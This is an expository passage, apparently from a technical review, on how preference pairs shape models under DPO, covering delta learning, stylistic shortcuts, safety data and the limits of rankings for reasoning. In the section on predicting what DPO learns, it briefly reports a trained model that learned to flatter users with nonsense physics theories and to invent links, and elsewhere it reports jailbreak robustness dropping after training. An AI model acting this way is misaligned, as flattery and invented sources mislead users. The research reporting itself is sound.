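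Neither method can detect a systematic error. If Reddit's voters always preferred a joke to an answer, a classifier could learn to predict every label, and Cleanlab would flag almost none of them.

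## When the difference between two answers matters more than their quality

A dataset with perfect labels can still consist of mediocre answers. Developers usually avoid this by having strong models write the chosen answers, which is expensive and stops working once no stronger model exists. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can instead learn from answers no better than its own. They propose that the gap in quality between the chosen and rejected answers, which they call the "delta", can be enough for DPO to improve a model, even when SFT on the same chosen answers makes it worse.

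### A test with headings

Bold section headings are easy to count, so Geng and colleagues first used the number of headings as a stand-in for quality. Before training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 headings per answer.

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| SFT on answers with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| SFT on answers with 2 headings | 2.9 |
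| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, both answers with 3 headings | 6.1 |

SFT on answers with two or three headings made the model write fewer headings than before. DPO on pairs where the answer with three headings was preferred to the one with two taught the model that more headings are better. It then wrote 81, far more than any answer in the training data, and turned nearly every word into a heading.

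The formula that Pan and colleagues derived for a fully trained DPO model helps explain this. Suppose the quality of the chosen answers, the rejected answers and the reference model's answers follows three normal distributions with the same variance and the means $\mu_w$, $\mu_l$ and $\mu_0$. The ratio of chosen to rejected probabilities then grows exponentially with quality, and the trained model's answers have the mean

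$$\mu_{\text{DPO}} = \mu_0 + \frac{\mu_w - \mu_l}{\beta}$$

if the variance is 1. An SFT model that fits its data perfectly ends up at $\mu_w$. The DPO result depends on the starting point and the gap, but not on how good the chosen answers are in absolute terms. The formula gets the direction right in all three DPO rows. It can't predict the exact numbers, because a real model has to extrapolate to answers unlike any in its data.

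### Matching Tülu 3 with small models

Geng and colleagues then tested the idea on the full training recipe for Tülu 3, a successor to TÜLU 2. Tülu 3's developers had collected answers to about 271,000 prompts, often from models with 70 billion parameters or more, and used GPT-4o to grade the answers at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but used Qwen 2.5 3B to write every chosen answer and Qwen 2.5 1.5B to write every rejected one. They always counted the larger model's answer as better, so the answers needed no grading. Generating them took about 6% of the original computation.

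| Model | MATH | GSM8K | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of 11 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B, which wrote the chosen answers | 63.1 | 77.7 | 17.8 | 57.5 |
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT before DPO | 31.2 | 76.0 | 12.2 | 57.2 |
| DPO, Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 42.6 | 83.4 | 36.1 | 63.4 |
| DPO, Llama 3B over 1B | 40.9 | 81.5 | 24.9 | 61.1 |
| DPO, Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 39.9 | 79.8 | 15.8 | 59.3 |
| DPO, original Tülu 3 data | 42.6 | 84.2 | 32.8 | 63.0 |

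Training on the cheap data worked as well as training on the expensive data. Even answers from Qwen 1.5B, which averages only 45.8 on these tests, raised the student model's average by 2.1 points.

However, some of these answers were weak only on average. Qwen 3B scores twice as high on MATH as the student model trained with its answers, so the gain on MATH doesn't show that a model can learn from answers worse than its own. The Llama result on GSM8K is better evidence, because Llama 3B scores 75.7 on that test, slightly below the student's initial 76.0, and the student reached 81.5 after training.

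SFT on the chosen answers helped only when the model that wrote them was stronger than the model being trained. In an earlier test, Geng and colleagues removed every UltraFeedback answer written by a model about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B or stronger. SFT on the remaining chosen answers lowered Llama-3.1-8B's average score from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5. DPO's gain was small, so its main advantage was avoiding the drop that SFT caused.

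Counting the larger model's answer as better is a crude rule, but GPT-4o agreed with it on 80.5% of the pairs. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average score of 62.9, slightly below the 63.4 from training on the rule's labels.

The Olmo developers later adopted the method. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that more SFT on reasoning written by Qwen3 32B made their model worse, but the same texts became useful DPO data when paired with much poorer answers. This shows that a model can learn from the contrast between two answers even after imitating the better one has stopped helping. It doesn't show that weak answers are enough, because the chosen answers came from a strong model.

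### How two weak teachers can improve a better student

Geng and colleagues prove a version of their hypothesis for a simple classifier that answers yes or no. The student and two teachers are each a direction in a space with many dimensions, and a model is more accurate the closer it points to the true direction $\theta^*$. Training rewards the answers of the better teacher, $\theta_c$, and penalises those of the worse one, $\theta_r$. Whenever the two agree, the reward and the penalty cancel. The average training step is therefore proportional to

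$$\frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}.$$

The component of this step along $\theta^*$ equals the difference between the two teachers' alignments with the truth, which is positive however weak the better teacher is. The rest of the step comes from the teachers' mistakes. In many dimensions, randomly chosen mistakes are nearly perpendicular to the student's own, so they rarely make the student's errors worse. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60% accuracy, at least 90% of possible teacher pairs help the student once there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

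The proof depends on most teachers' mistakes being unrelated to the student's. Two real language models can differ in habits that have nothing to do with quality, such as how often they use lists, and a student can learn these as easily as it learns to be correct.

### Whether better chosen answers still help

Pan and colleagues concluded that the quality of the chosen answers matters most, and they used the same starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT. Their experiments also included pairs of poor answers. A reward model graded five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt from "best" to "worst", and they trained on different combinations:

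| Chosen / rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 12.7 | 76.8 | 62.1 |
| Low / worst | 25.8 | 79.3 | 61.4 |
| High / worst | 30.9 | 79.5 | 63.7 |
| Best / worst | 36.5 | 80.4 | 64.8 |
| Best / high | 33.6 | 79.0 | 62.5 |

Training on pairs of poor answers doubled the AlpacaEval 2 score, as delta learning predicts. But replacing the chosen answers with the best ones added another 10.7 points, which supports Pan and colleagues' conclusion.

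The two groups agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Geng and colleagues trained on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models and found that a wider quality gap between chosen and rejected answers helped only up to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale. Pan and colleagues found that making the rejected answers worse helped little once the gap was clear. Both found that very weak chosen answers limit the gain.

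The two studies disagree about the benefit of chosen answers that are much better than the student's own. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, such answers added little to the average score across 11 tests. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, they added a lot on AlpacaEval 2 but only about a point on GSM8K. The judge model in AlpacaEval 2 probably uses criteria similar to those of the reward model that graded the training answers. Both findings can therefore be true, since a clear gap between chosen and rejected answers is enough for much of the improvement on tests with fixed answers, while better examples still help a developer who wants answers that judges rate highly.

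High-quality answers aren't enough without a suitable gap in quality between them. When Geng and colleagues paired answers from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model with answers from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter one, DPO made the student model worse. Both answers became less probable during training. The researchers suspect this does more harm when both answers are much better than the student's own, because the student is then moving away from good behaviour.

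### Pairs with almost no gap

If DPO learns from the gap between two answers, pairs with a small gap should teach it little. *Less is More* (2025) found that the gaps in HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback and a set of Reddit summaries cluster around zero. It treats pairs with near-zero gaps as ambiguous, and in its experiments the training loss fell more slowly on them than on pairs with larger gaps. Developers often discard such ambiguous pairs.

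Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) agree in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* that these pairs are bad for DPO, but they found another use for them. Their method, MixDPO, sorts UltraFeedback pairs by the difference between the two answers' ratings. It trains with DPO on the clear pairs, starting with the widest gaps, then runs SFT on the chosen answers of the 7,387 closest pairs.

| Training of Llama-3-8B | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
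|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 3.7 | 3.9 | 4.82 |
| DPO on all pairs | 9.4 | 20.4 | 5.94 |
| SelectiveDPO, which drops difficult pairs | 8.9 | 20.5 | 5.82 |
| MixDPO | 14.4 | 16.6 | 6.17 |

MixDPO scored highest on two of the tests but lower than plain DPO on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. Its results also depend on how a close pair is defined. When Pang and colleagues raised the threshold from a rating difference of 0.5 to 1.5, about half the data went to SFT and the AlpacaEval 2 score fell to 3.8, close to its starting value.

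The method makes sense for UltraFeedback, where many close pairs contain two good answers that are useful for SFT. In the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF, both answers are often confused or harmful, and the same method would train the model to copy them. A developer therefore needs to know how good the answers in a close pair are before deciding whether to keep the pair.

### When style predicts the label

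A large gap between the two answers can also fail to improve a model. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) took the prompts from a preference dataset built for OLMo2-1B-SFT and replaced the answers, with a larger model always writing the chosen one and a smaller model the rejected one. The original dataset, with answers from many models and labels from a judge model, raised OLMo2-1B-SFT's average on four tests by 4.8 points. The new pairs lowered it by 0.1 on average, a much worse result than Geng and colleagues' findings would suggest. Six other models also gained less from a fixed pair, although the larger model's answers were better overall.

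They trace the problem to habits that reveal which model wrote an answer. Suppose the larger model uses headings in a share $p_c$ of its answers and the smaller one in a share $p_r$. Someone who always picks the answer with headings, and tosses a coin when both or neither have them, is right with probability

$$p_c(1-p_r) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[p_c\,p_r + (1-p_c)(1-p_r)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(p_c - p_r).$$

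Suppose the chosen answers come from one model and the rejected answers from another, and a stylistic habit appears in 80% of the chosen answers and 30% of the rejected ones. A rule that picks the answer with the habit, and guesses at random when both or neither has it, picks the chosen answer 75% of the time without using the content. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't help, because their habits stay the same.

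Length was the most obvious cue. Qwen3-4B's answers were longer than Qwen3-0.6B's in 82% of pairs, while in the original dataset the chosen answer was longer in 55%. Formatting could be an even stronger cue. On GSM8K problems, a simple classifier used only features such as bold type and hash signs to separate chosen from rejected answers. It scored 83% for one pair of models and 100% for another, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect.

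During training, the models also learned to rank the fixed-pair answers much more accurately than those in the original dataset, but they improved less on the tests. One would expect this if they were learning style instead of quality. Curci and colleagues didn't remove the style differences and retrain, so this explanation is unproven.

They tested it indirectly by drawing answers from nine models of different strengths. A model's habit then appears sometimes in the chosen answer and sometimes in the rejected one, which makes it a weaker cue. The average gain rose from 0.8 to 2.0 points for Gemma2-2B and from 0.6 to 1.5 for Qwen2-1.5B, but didn't improve for Mistral-7B. All the gains remained well below those from the original dataset, so using a variety of models solved only part of the problem.

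These results don't refute Geng and colleagues' experiments, which used different prompts and mostly stronger students. The length cue also differed, since the chosen answers in Geng and colleagues' best dataset were slightly shorter on average than the rejected ones, perhaps because the smallest models sometimes repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. But length can't be the whole explanation, because Curci and colleagues also got poor results from Olmo models whose answers were about equally long.

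### The same problem in safety training

The delta learning recipe improved general ability but made the model less safe. Geng and colleagues' best model averaged 85.5 on six safety tests, compared with 93.2 before DPO and 87.3 after training on the original Tülu 3 data. It refused openly unsafe requests as often as before, but its score on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safety training, fell from 90.1 to 74.7.

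Geng and colleagues suggest that the safety gap was in the wrong direction, since Qwen 3B is easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B. This can't be the full explanation, because Llama 3B resists jailbreaks better than Llama 1B, and training on that pair still lowered the score to 82.0. They also suspect that the prompts, which were the same in all the datasets, may seldom have produced a useful contrast in safety.

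Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, studied safety data directly. They gave six models SFT on general and safety data, then DPO on 10,000 pairs with prompts from SafeRLHF. Only the source of the answers varied. GPT-4o then judged how many of 100 adversarial test prompts drew a fully harmful answer from each model. These are the percentages for three of the models:

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Qwen2.5-7B |
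|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-preferred answer from the dataset | The model's own | 64 | 56 | 68 |
| GPT-4o's answer | The model's own | 56 | 52 | 66 |
| A larger model's answer | The model's own | 50 | 62 | 68 |
| Best from 11 models | Worst from 11 models | 30 | 5 | 39 |
| Human-labelled pairs from the dataset | | 27 | 25 | 41 |
| The model's own best | The model's own worst | 16 | 3 | 29 |

All six models were safest when trained on pairs of their own answers, with a reward model choosing the best and worst. Llama-3.1-8B's share of harmful answers was more than three times as high when the chosen answers came from GPT-4o instead. These figures were all measured after DPO, so they compare the methods but don't show whether any of them made a model less safe than it was before.

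Llama-3.1-8B's average on five general tests stayed between 56% and 58% whatever the source of the answers, so the results barely support the claim in the paper's abstract that data from several models improves performance on general tasks. A developer who checked only those tests would have missed the difference in safety.

When each pair contained one answer from GPT-4o and one from the model itself, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps. A simple linear classifier could also tell the two groups apart almost perfectly. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models learned surface cues that separate the sources. A model could achieve a low loss by sounding like GPT-4o, whether or not its answers were safe.

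The exact cue is unknown. Wang and colleagues tried to remove three possible cues from the pairs with human-preferred answers. The success rate on test prompts was 51% before these changes, 49% after matching average length, 60% after removing formatting marks, and 53% after matching how closely the answers addressed the prompt. With 100 test prompts, most of these differences could be due to chance.

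Some of the difference may arise because, when a model's own answer was already a safe refusal, pairing it with GPT-4o's refusal trained the model away from refusing in its own words. A reward model that picks the best and worst answers makes such pairs less likely, so the fairest comparison is between the two recipes in the table that used one. Of those two, the recipe using the model's own answers still did better. With it, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers 16% of the time, compared with 30% for the other recipe.

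Safer-Instruct got good results with pairs whose two answers came from very different sources, which fits the paper's conjecture that similar answers give DPO too little to learn from. In its safety pairs, though, the rejected answer came from a collection of harmful text, so the answers differed in safety as well as style. Wang and colleagues found that models were safest when trained on moderately different answers, which a simple classifier could tell apart only some of the time.

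### Predicting what DPO will learn

Developers can look for unwanted contrasts before training. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) did this for Dolci, the open dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs used to train the Olmo models.

Like Movva and colleagues, they used a sparse autoencoder to find recurring features, but they applied it to the internal activity of the model they planned to train, a version of Llama-3.1-8B. They grouped related features into concepts, such as refusals or religious discussion. For each pair, a feature counts as +1 if it appears only in the chosen answer, −1 if it appears only in the rejected one and 0 otherwise. The averages predict which concepts DPO will strengthen or weaken.

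They then ran DPO and compared the model's answers before and after. For concepts measured across whole groups of similar answers, the predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in the actual changes ($R^2$ = 0.9). For changes tied to a particular kind of prompt, $R^2$ was 0.58. Many of those prompt groups made up only about 0.1% of the data, so their effects were harder to predict. The test prompts also came from Dolci, so the predictions may be less accurate for other kinds of requests.

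The method found pairs in which the chosen answer complied with an unsafe request and the rejected one refused. Many of the requests presented the harmful task as fiction. As expected from such pairs, the model scored lower on safety after DPO than before. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a less technical account of the same work, describes other effects that were surprising. The model learned to add links, nearly all of them invented, to answers about sensitive topics. It also learned to praise users who proposed nonsensical theories of physics, although an overall test for flattery showed almost no change.

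Some of the problems were easier to fix once they had been found. Goodfire reports that training on corrected data kept most of DPO's general gains without the loss of safety. In a separate experiment on harmful answers, Goodfire swapped the chosen and rejected answers in the pairs most responsible for them, which reduced the behaviour by 78%. The fixes for the invented links and the flattery about physics only partly worked. Goodfire sells a tool based on this research, so tests by other groups would be useful.

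### What this means for human preference data

Voters and labelers can choose only between the answers they are shown, which usually differ in more than quality. On Reddit, the quirks of individual writers largely cancel out over thousands of authors, as the habits of individual models do in a dataset with answers from many different models. The traits that voters consistently reward, such as anecdotes and a lack of caveats, don't cancel out, and DPO learns them along with any real helpfulness.

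In HH-RLHF, the same model often wrote both answers, so there are fewer clues to who wrote each one. But when the two answers are about equally safe, they often differ mainly in wording or length. If a crowdworker picks the clearer of two harmful replies, DPO trains the model to be clearer rather than safer.

A cue can have a large effect even if it rarely decides the label. In only 16% of the Chatbot Arena votes, one answer refused and the other complied, and the refusal lost about 65% of the time. A rule that picked the complying answer in those pairs and guessed in the rest would match only about 52% of all labels. Developers should therefore check for shortcuts within each type of prompt as well as across the whole dataset.

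Length is the easiest shortcut to reduce. The original DPO loss sums log-probabilities over all tokens, so a long answer can change the margin more than a short one. The length-normalised version divides each answer's total by its token count. Curci and colleagues used this version, but their fixed pairs still did poorly, so length normalisation doesn't solve the wider problem of style.

Before running DPO, a developer can train a small classifier to predict the votes from length and formatting alone. If it does well, the pairs probably teach a good deal of style, and the developer can balance those features or collect answers that look more alike. Some differences in style reflect real quality, so removing all of them would go too far. In Geng and colleagues' data, Qwen 3B sometimes worked through a problem step by step where Qwen 1.5B gave only the final answer. A filter that kept only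 pairs of equal length would discard many of those examples.

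## Why preference data teaches little reasoning

Training TÜLU 2 on half a million forum comparisons left its reasoning score almost unchanged, and even UltraFeedback raised it by only 3.1 points. Wrong labels and unsuitable questions explain part of this. But Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) argue in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* that perfect labels wouldn't solve the problem, because a ranking shows which answer is better but not by how much.

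### What a ranking leaves out

Zhao and colleagues picture a pretrained model as a set of strategies for answering questions, such as writing out a solution directly or stopping often to check for mistakes. In this picture, later training only changes which of these strategies the model uses for each question. The model can't always pick the ideal strategy, because it faces far more questions than it can tell apart. The developer wants the highest average utility, where utility measures how good an answer is, but the preference labels show only which of two answers has the higher utility.

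Suppose a model faces ten kinds of maths problem, seven easy and three hard, and can't tell in advance which are hard. These are the success rates of three invented strategies:

| Strategy | Seven easy kinds | Three hard kinds | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 95% | 20% | 72.5% |
| Careful | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Rambling | 60% | 30% | 51% |

For each kind of problem, a perfect annotator prefers the strategy with the higher success rate. Careful and Rambling both lose to Direct on the seven easy kinds and beat it on the three hard ones. The annotator's labels therefore give them identical records against Direct, even though switching from Direct to Careful would raise the average success rate by 17.5 points and switching to Rambling would lower it by 21.5. Comparing Careful with Rambling shows that Careful is better, but not that it beats Direct on average. Collecting more labels would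 only repeat the same wins and losses.

The central theorem in the paper is more general. For any pretrained model and any method of learning from rankings, some goal exists for which

$$\frac{\text{average utility of the best reachable model}}{\text{average utility of the trained model}} \ge c\,\sqrt{S},$$

where $S$ is the number of strategies and $c$ is a constant. This holds even with unlimited, error-free labels that the developer collects during training.

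A simplified version of the proof shows where the loss comes from. Suppose there are 100 strategies and ten equally large groups of questions that the model can't tell apart, each group with a different best strategy. Whatever the training method, the model will use at least one of these ten strategies no more than a tenth of the time. Suppose that strategy has utility 1 in the group where it is best and every other strategy there has utility almost 0, while on all other questions every strategy has utility of about 0.01. Tiny differences in utility keep the rankings the same, so the training method has no way to detect this. The trained model averages at most 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.019. A model that always used the rarely chosen strategy would average 0.109, almost six times as much.

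### Why careful answers lose comparisons

Rankings especially undervalue strategies that do fairly well on every question but seldom come first. Earlier work showed that standard reinforcement learning from human feedback ranks strategies as the Borda count would, a voting system in which a candidate earns one point for each rival it beats on each ballot. Suppose strategy A has utilities of 1, 1 and 0 on three questions, B has 0, 0 and 1, and C has 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. C has the highest total utility, 2.6 compared with 2 for A. But if each question counts as a ballot, A wins the Borda count with four points, while C gets three and B two.

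Zhao and colleagues argue that backtracking, in which a model goes back to check or redo a step, is this kind of compromise. They tested DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, on ten problems and found that the great majority of its backtracks corrected nothing. Backtracking can still help, since the model has no way to identify its wrong steps in advance, but on an easy problem it only makes the solution longer.

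To see how annotators would treat backtracking, they had Gemini 2.0 Flash write ten solutions to each of 100 problems, 50 from MATH and 50 from LiveBench, a mixed set of recent test questions. They then paired correct solutions to the same problem, one with backtracking and one without. A stronger model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, acted as the annotator. With standard labelling instructions, it chose the solution without backtracking in 78% of the MATH pairs and the one with backtracking in 22%. On LiveBench, the figures were 52% without and 41% with. When they asked it only which solution was better, it chose the one without backtracking in 94% of the MATH pairs and 70% of the LiveBench pairs.

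Length explains some of this, because these pairs compared the shortest direct solution with the longest one that backtracked. When the shortest solutions of each kind were compared, the direct one still won 72% of the MATH pairs. It won 56% of the LiveBench pairs, but that could be chance because there were at most 50 of them.

Most of these labels are reasonable, since both solutions are correct and the direct one is easier to read. They do harm when a model trained on them also skips checking on problems where it would have caught an error. Real data is probably less one-sided than the experiment's, which left out every pair in which only the backtracking solution was correct. People may also judge differently from Gemini.

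There is also some evidence from training. *ChainPrune* (2026) reports that training a model with DPO or its variant SimPO worsens its reasoning when the chosen answer in each pair is the shorter chain of reasoning. The paper attributes the decline to the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers rising or falling together, so the loss of backtracking may not be the cause.

### What the theorem assumes

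The theorem is about the worst case. It proves that a bad goal exists for every model and method, but it doesn't prove that good reasoning is such a goal. The link to reasoning depends on the small backtracking experiment. The theorem also doesn't apply to training that gives a model new abilities, or to models that recognise which problems need care. In the example, a model that could recognise the three hard kinds of problem would follow the rankings exactly, using Direct on the easy kinds and Careful on the hard ones, and would solve 93.5% of the problems.

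Its main version also assumes that labels don't show how strong a preference is. Under the Bradley-Terry model behind DPO, labels do reflect strength, because annotators disagree more about close pairs. If utility equals the success rate, Direct would get about 51% of the votes on an easy problem where it leads by 0.05, and Careful would get about 67% on a hard one where it leads by 0.70. The votes would show that Careful's lead is larger only if many people judged the same pair and their disagreement followed this formula. Zhao and colleagues prove that under a slightly different formula, in which an answer's chance of winning is its share of the two answers' combined utility, the worst-case loss is even larger, proportional to $S$ instead of $\sqrt{S}$.

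Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove a related result in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* and give a simpler objection, which is that vote shares don't show how strongly people prefer an answer. Nearly everyone would prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and sound medical advice to dangerous advice. The better answer in each pair gets almost 100% of the votes, so Bradley-Terry treats the two improvements as equally important.

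A few direct ratings can supply the missing information. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting rule that keeps the loss within a constant factor when given the rankings and a number of ratings proportional to $\log^2 S$. Whitfill and Slocum asked annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one, for more than 25,000 pairs from HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. Labelling took roughly 6 to 10% longer. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained by DPO, though the DPO model wasn't trained on the scale it had to predict. They also report better scores on Arena-Hard, which isn't mainly a test of reasoning.

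### One label for a whole solution

In real preference data, an annotator who compares two long solutions usually judges the finished text, even though a solution can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning or the wrong one after mostly sound work. Forum answers seldom contain a derivation that a reader could check line by line.

Even a correct label doesn't identify the step that failed. The log-probability of a solution is the sum of the log-probabilities of its steps $s_1, s_2, \dots$,

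$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(s_t \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_{t-1}),$$

so DPO applies the same weight, $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, to every step of the solution. Suppose each solution has 20 steps, each step is right 95% of the time, and any mistake spoils the result. About 36% of solutions are then correct, and the wrong ones contain 1.6 wrong steps on average. When DPO lowers the probability of a wrong solution, it pushes down about 18 good steps along with the bad ones.

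Training on preference pairs penalizes good steps that appear in rejected solutions. Good steps also appear in chosen solutions, so most of this penalty cancels over many pairs, but that takes a lot of data. Within a pair, the effect on shared steps cancels exactly only if the two solutions are word for word the same until one goes wrong, which is rare in forum comparisons. One remedy is to label each step, as people did for PRM800K. Zhao and colleagues note that many methods for rewarding individual steps still need a checker with access to the right answer.

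### Pairs sorted by correctness

DPO can improve reasoning a great deal when a program decides which answer is chosen, instead of a person judging by taste. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) had Llama-2-70B-chat write 30 solutions to each GSM8K training problem. They paired solutions that reached the right final answer with ones that didn't, which gave 55,000 to 60,000 pairs. The model trained on these pairs then wrote new solutions for the next round. They added an SFT term to the DPO loss so that the chosen solutions would gain probability.

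| Training | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 12.5 | 77.8 |
| SFT on the chosen solutions | 65.2 | 16.8 | 79.8 |
| Plain DPO | 61.8 | 12.4 | 82.8 |
| DPO with the SFT term, one round | 73.1 | 17.7 | 84.8 |
| DPO with the SFT term, last round | 81.6 | 20.8 | 86.7 |

Correct labels alone were not enough. Plain DPO on the same pairs did worse than SFT on two of the three tests, and on GSM8K the probability of the chosen solutions fell during training. Fresh solutions also helped. A second round brought the GSM8K score to 78.0, while doubling the pairs in the first round brought it only to 74.8. Nobody checked the reasoning steps. The ARC-C score rose even though some chosen solutions to its science questions must have contained bad reasoning, since a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time.

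An experiment on a newer model supports the same conclusion. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths problems, again pairing correct with incorrect solutions. DPO on solutions written before training raised its score on MATH500, a 500-problem sample of MATH, from 47.4% to 53.7%. The score rose to 58.9% when the solutions came from a copy of the model refreshed every 100 updates, and to 58.7% when the copy was refreshed at every update. The standard errors are between one and two points, so the two schedules worked about equally well.

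GRPO, a reinforcement learning method widely used for reasoning models, reached 58.1%. It has the model write a group of solutions to each problem, then makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) shows mathematically that GRPO with automatic marking amounts to a weighted contrast between successes and failures. DPO and GRPO can therefore learn from much the same contrast. Both differ from training on Reddit votes in the source of the label.

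Sorting by correctness also avoids the problem in the theorem, at least when an answer is simply right or wrong. Compare single solutions by Careful and Direct, and call it a tie when both succeed or both fail. Careful's average wins minus its losses are then

$$\Pr(\text{only Careful right}) - \Pr(\text{only Direct right}) = \Pr(\text{Careful right}) - \Pr(\text{Direct right}).$$

Cases where both are right cancel out in the difference. With the success rates in the example, the difference is 17.5 points in Careful's favour, which equals its lead in average success. Zhao and colleagues similarly suggest telling human annotators to call a tie unless one answer is much better, but they expect this to work only where a coarse idea of success is enough.

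DPO needs reliable comparisons to improve reasoning. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (2025), Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt found that DPO improved a model on GSM8K when the comparisons were based on the known answers, but not when they were based on the judgments of a small, error-prone model.

Reasoning training now relies mainly on answers that a program can check. In maths, the program compares the final answer with a known one and accepts equivalent forms, such as 2/4 and 0.5. In programming, it can run tests, and a proof checker can verify a formal proof. Research reports and travel plans have no such check, so developers still need human judgement for them, and the limits of rankings still apply.

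### How much each example teaches

Preference pairs also teach less per example than worked solutions when a model hasn't yet learned to reason in steps. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) split up to 20,000 examples between SFT and DPO in each of more than 1,000 training runs, mainly on the base models Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. With fewer than 1,000 examples, SFT alone did best. With more examples, a larger share of preference pairs worked better, as long as some SFT came first. On school maths, 5,000 examples with a quarter used for SFT worked about as well as 20,000 with three quarters used for SFT.

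DPO without SFT barely improved maths results, even with 10,000 pairs. Raghavendra and colleagues read 50 of Llama's answers and found that the pretrained model often gave a word or a phrase with no working. DPO encouraged some step-by-step reasoning but didn't teach the required format. Spending under 10% of the budget on SFT before DPO improved GSM8K results by 15 to 20%. In a summary of the research, Raghavendra writes that preference tuning has a weaker signal per sample, and that a model that has already learned the style can use this signal to become more accurate.

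Lowering $\beta$ helped a little, which is consistent with DPO keeping the model close to a reference model that rarely writes out its working. But even the best mix of SFT and DPO gave only modest gains in maths over SFT alone. Preference pairs weren't much cheaper to collect, either. GPT-4o's labels cost about half as much as its worked solutions, and published estimates suggest that human labels and human solutions cost similar amounts.

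### When safety data damages reasoning

Fine-tuning for another purpose can also remove reasoning ability that a model already has. In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) trained two reasoning models on three safety datasets (R2D-R1, SafeChain and STAR-1), which contain long chains of reasoning about how to respond to a request. The datasets don't record human preferences, but the results show how SFT on answers chosen for safety can affect reasoning.

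AttaQ and AIR-Bench measure safety on a scale from 0 to 1. GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and AIME is a maths competition for strong school students. Higher scores are better on all of them.

| Training | AttaQ | AIR-Bench | GPQA-Diamond | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B** | 0.37 | 0.26 | 49.2 | 46.3 | 30.5 |
| SFT on R2D-R1 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 46.5 | 39.6 | 29.4 |
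| SFT on SafeChain | 0.37 | 0.25 | 48.5 | 42.6 | 28.6 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 47.5 | 46.9 | 31.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.78 | 0.66 | 49.7 | 49.5 | 32.1 |
| **Qwen3-8B** | 0.73 | 0.40 | 59.5 | 74.2 | 40.6 |
| SFT on R2D-R1 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 51.8 | 60.1 | 36.0 |
| SFT on SafeChain | 0.49 | 0.29 | 57.0 | 67.6 | 39.1 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 59.8 | 74.7 | 42.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.81 | 0.58 | 58.3 | 75.2 | 44.1 |

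Training on the SafeChain dataset made Qwen3-8B less safe and worse at reasoning, while STAR-1 improved safety with little or no loss of reasoning ability. On the R2D-R1 data, a preference method that contrasts safe with unsafe reasoning harmed reasoning less than SFT did. Qwen3-8B scored 68.3 on AIME 2024 with the preference method and 60.1 with SFT.

Reinforcement learning used STAR-1's prompts and trained the model on its own answers, scored by a reward model. Jia and colleagues suggest that this method preserves a model's tendency to explore. They measured the uncertainty in the DeepSeek model's next-word predictions after words like "wait" and "hmm" as it worked on AIME problems. SFT on STAR-1 reduced this uncertainty from 3.12 to 2.73, while reinforcement learning reduced it only to 3.00. But the SFT model's AIME scores didn't fall, so lower uncertainty doesn't necessarily mean worse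 reasoning.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that the damage comes from training a model on text unlike its own. They had s1.1-7B, a small reasoning model, restate the reasoning and answer in each safety example in its own words. If a restatement was too long or turned into a comment on the task, they kept the original text. They then ran SFT on the same model with either the original or the rewritten examples. Before training, it averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests and gave safe answers 38.3% of the time.

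| Dataset | Reasoning, original | Reasoning, rewritten | Safety, original | Safety, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
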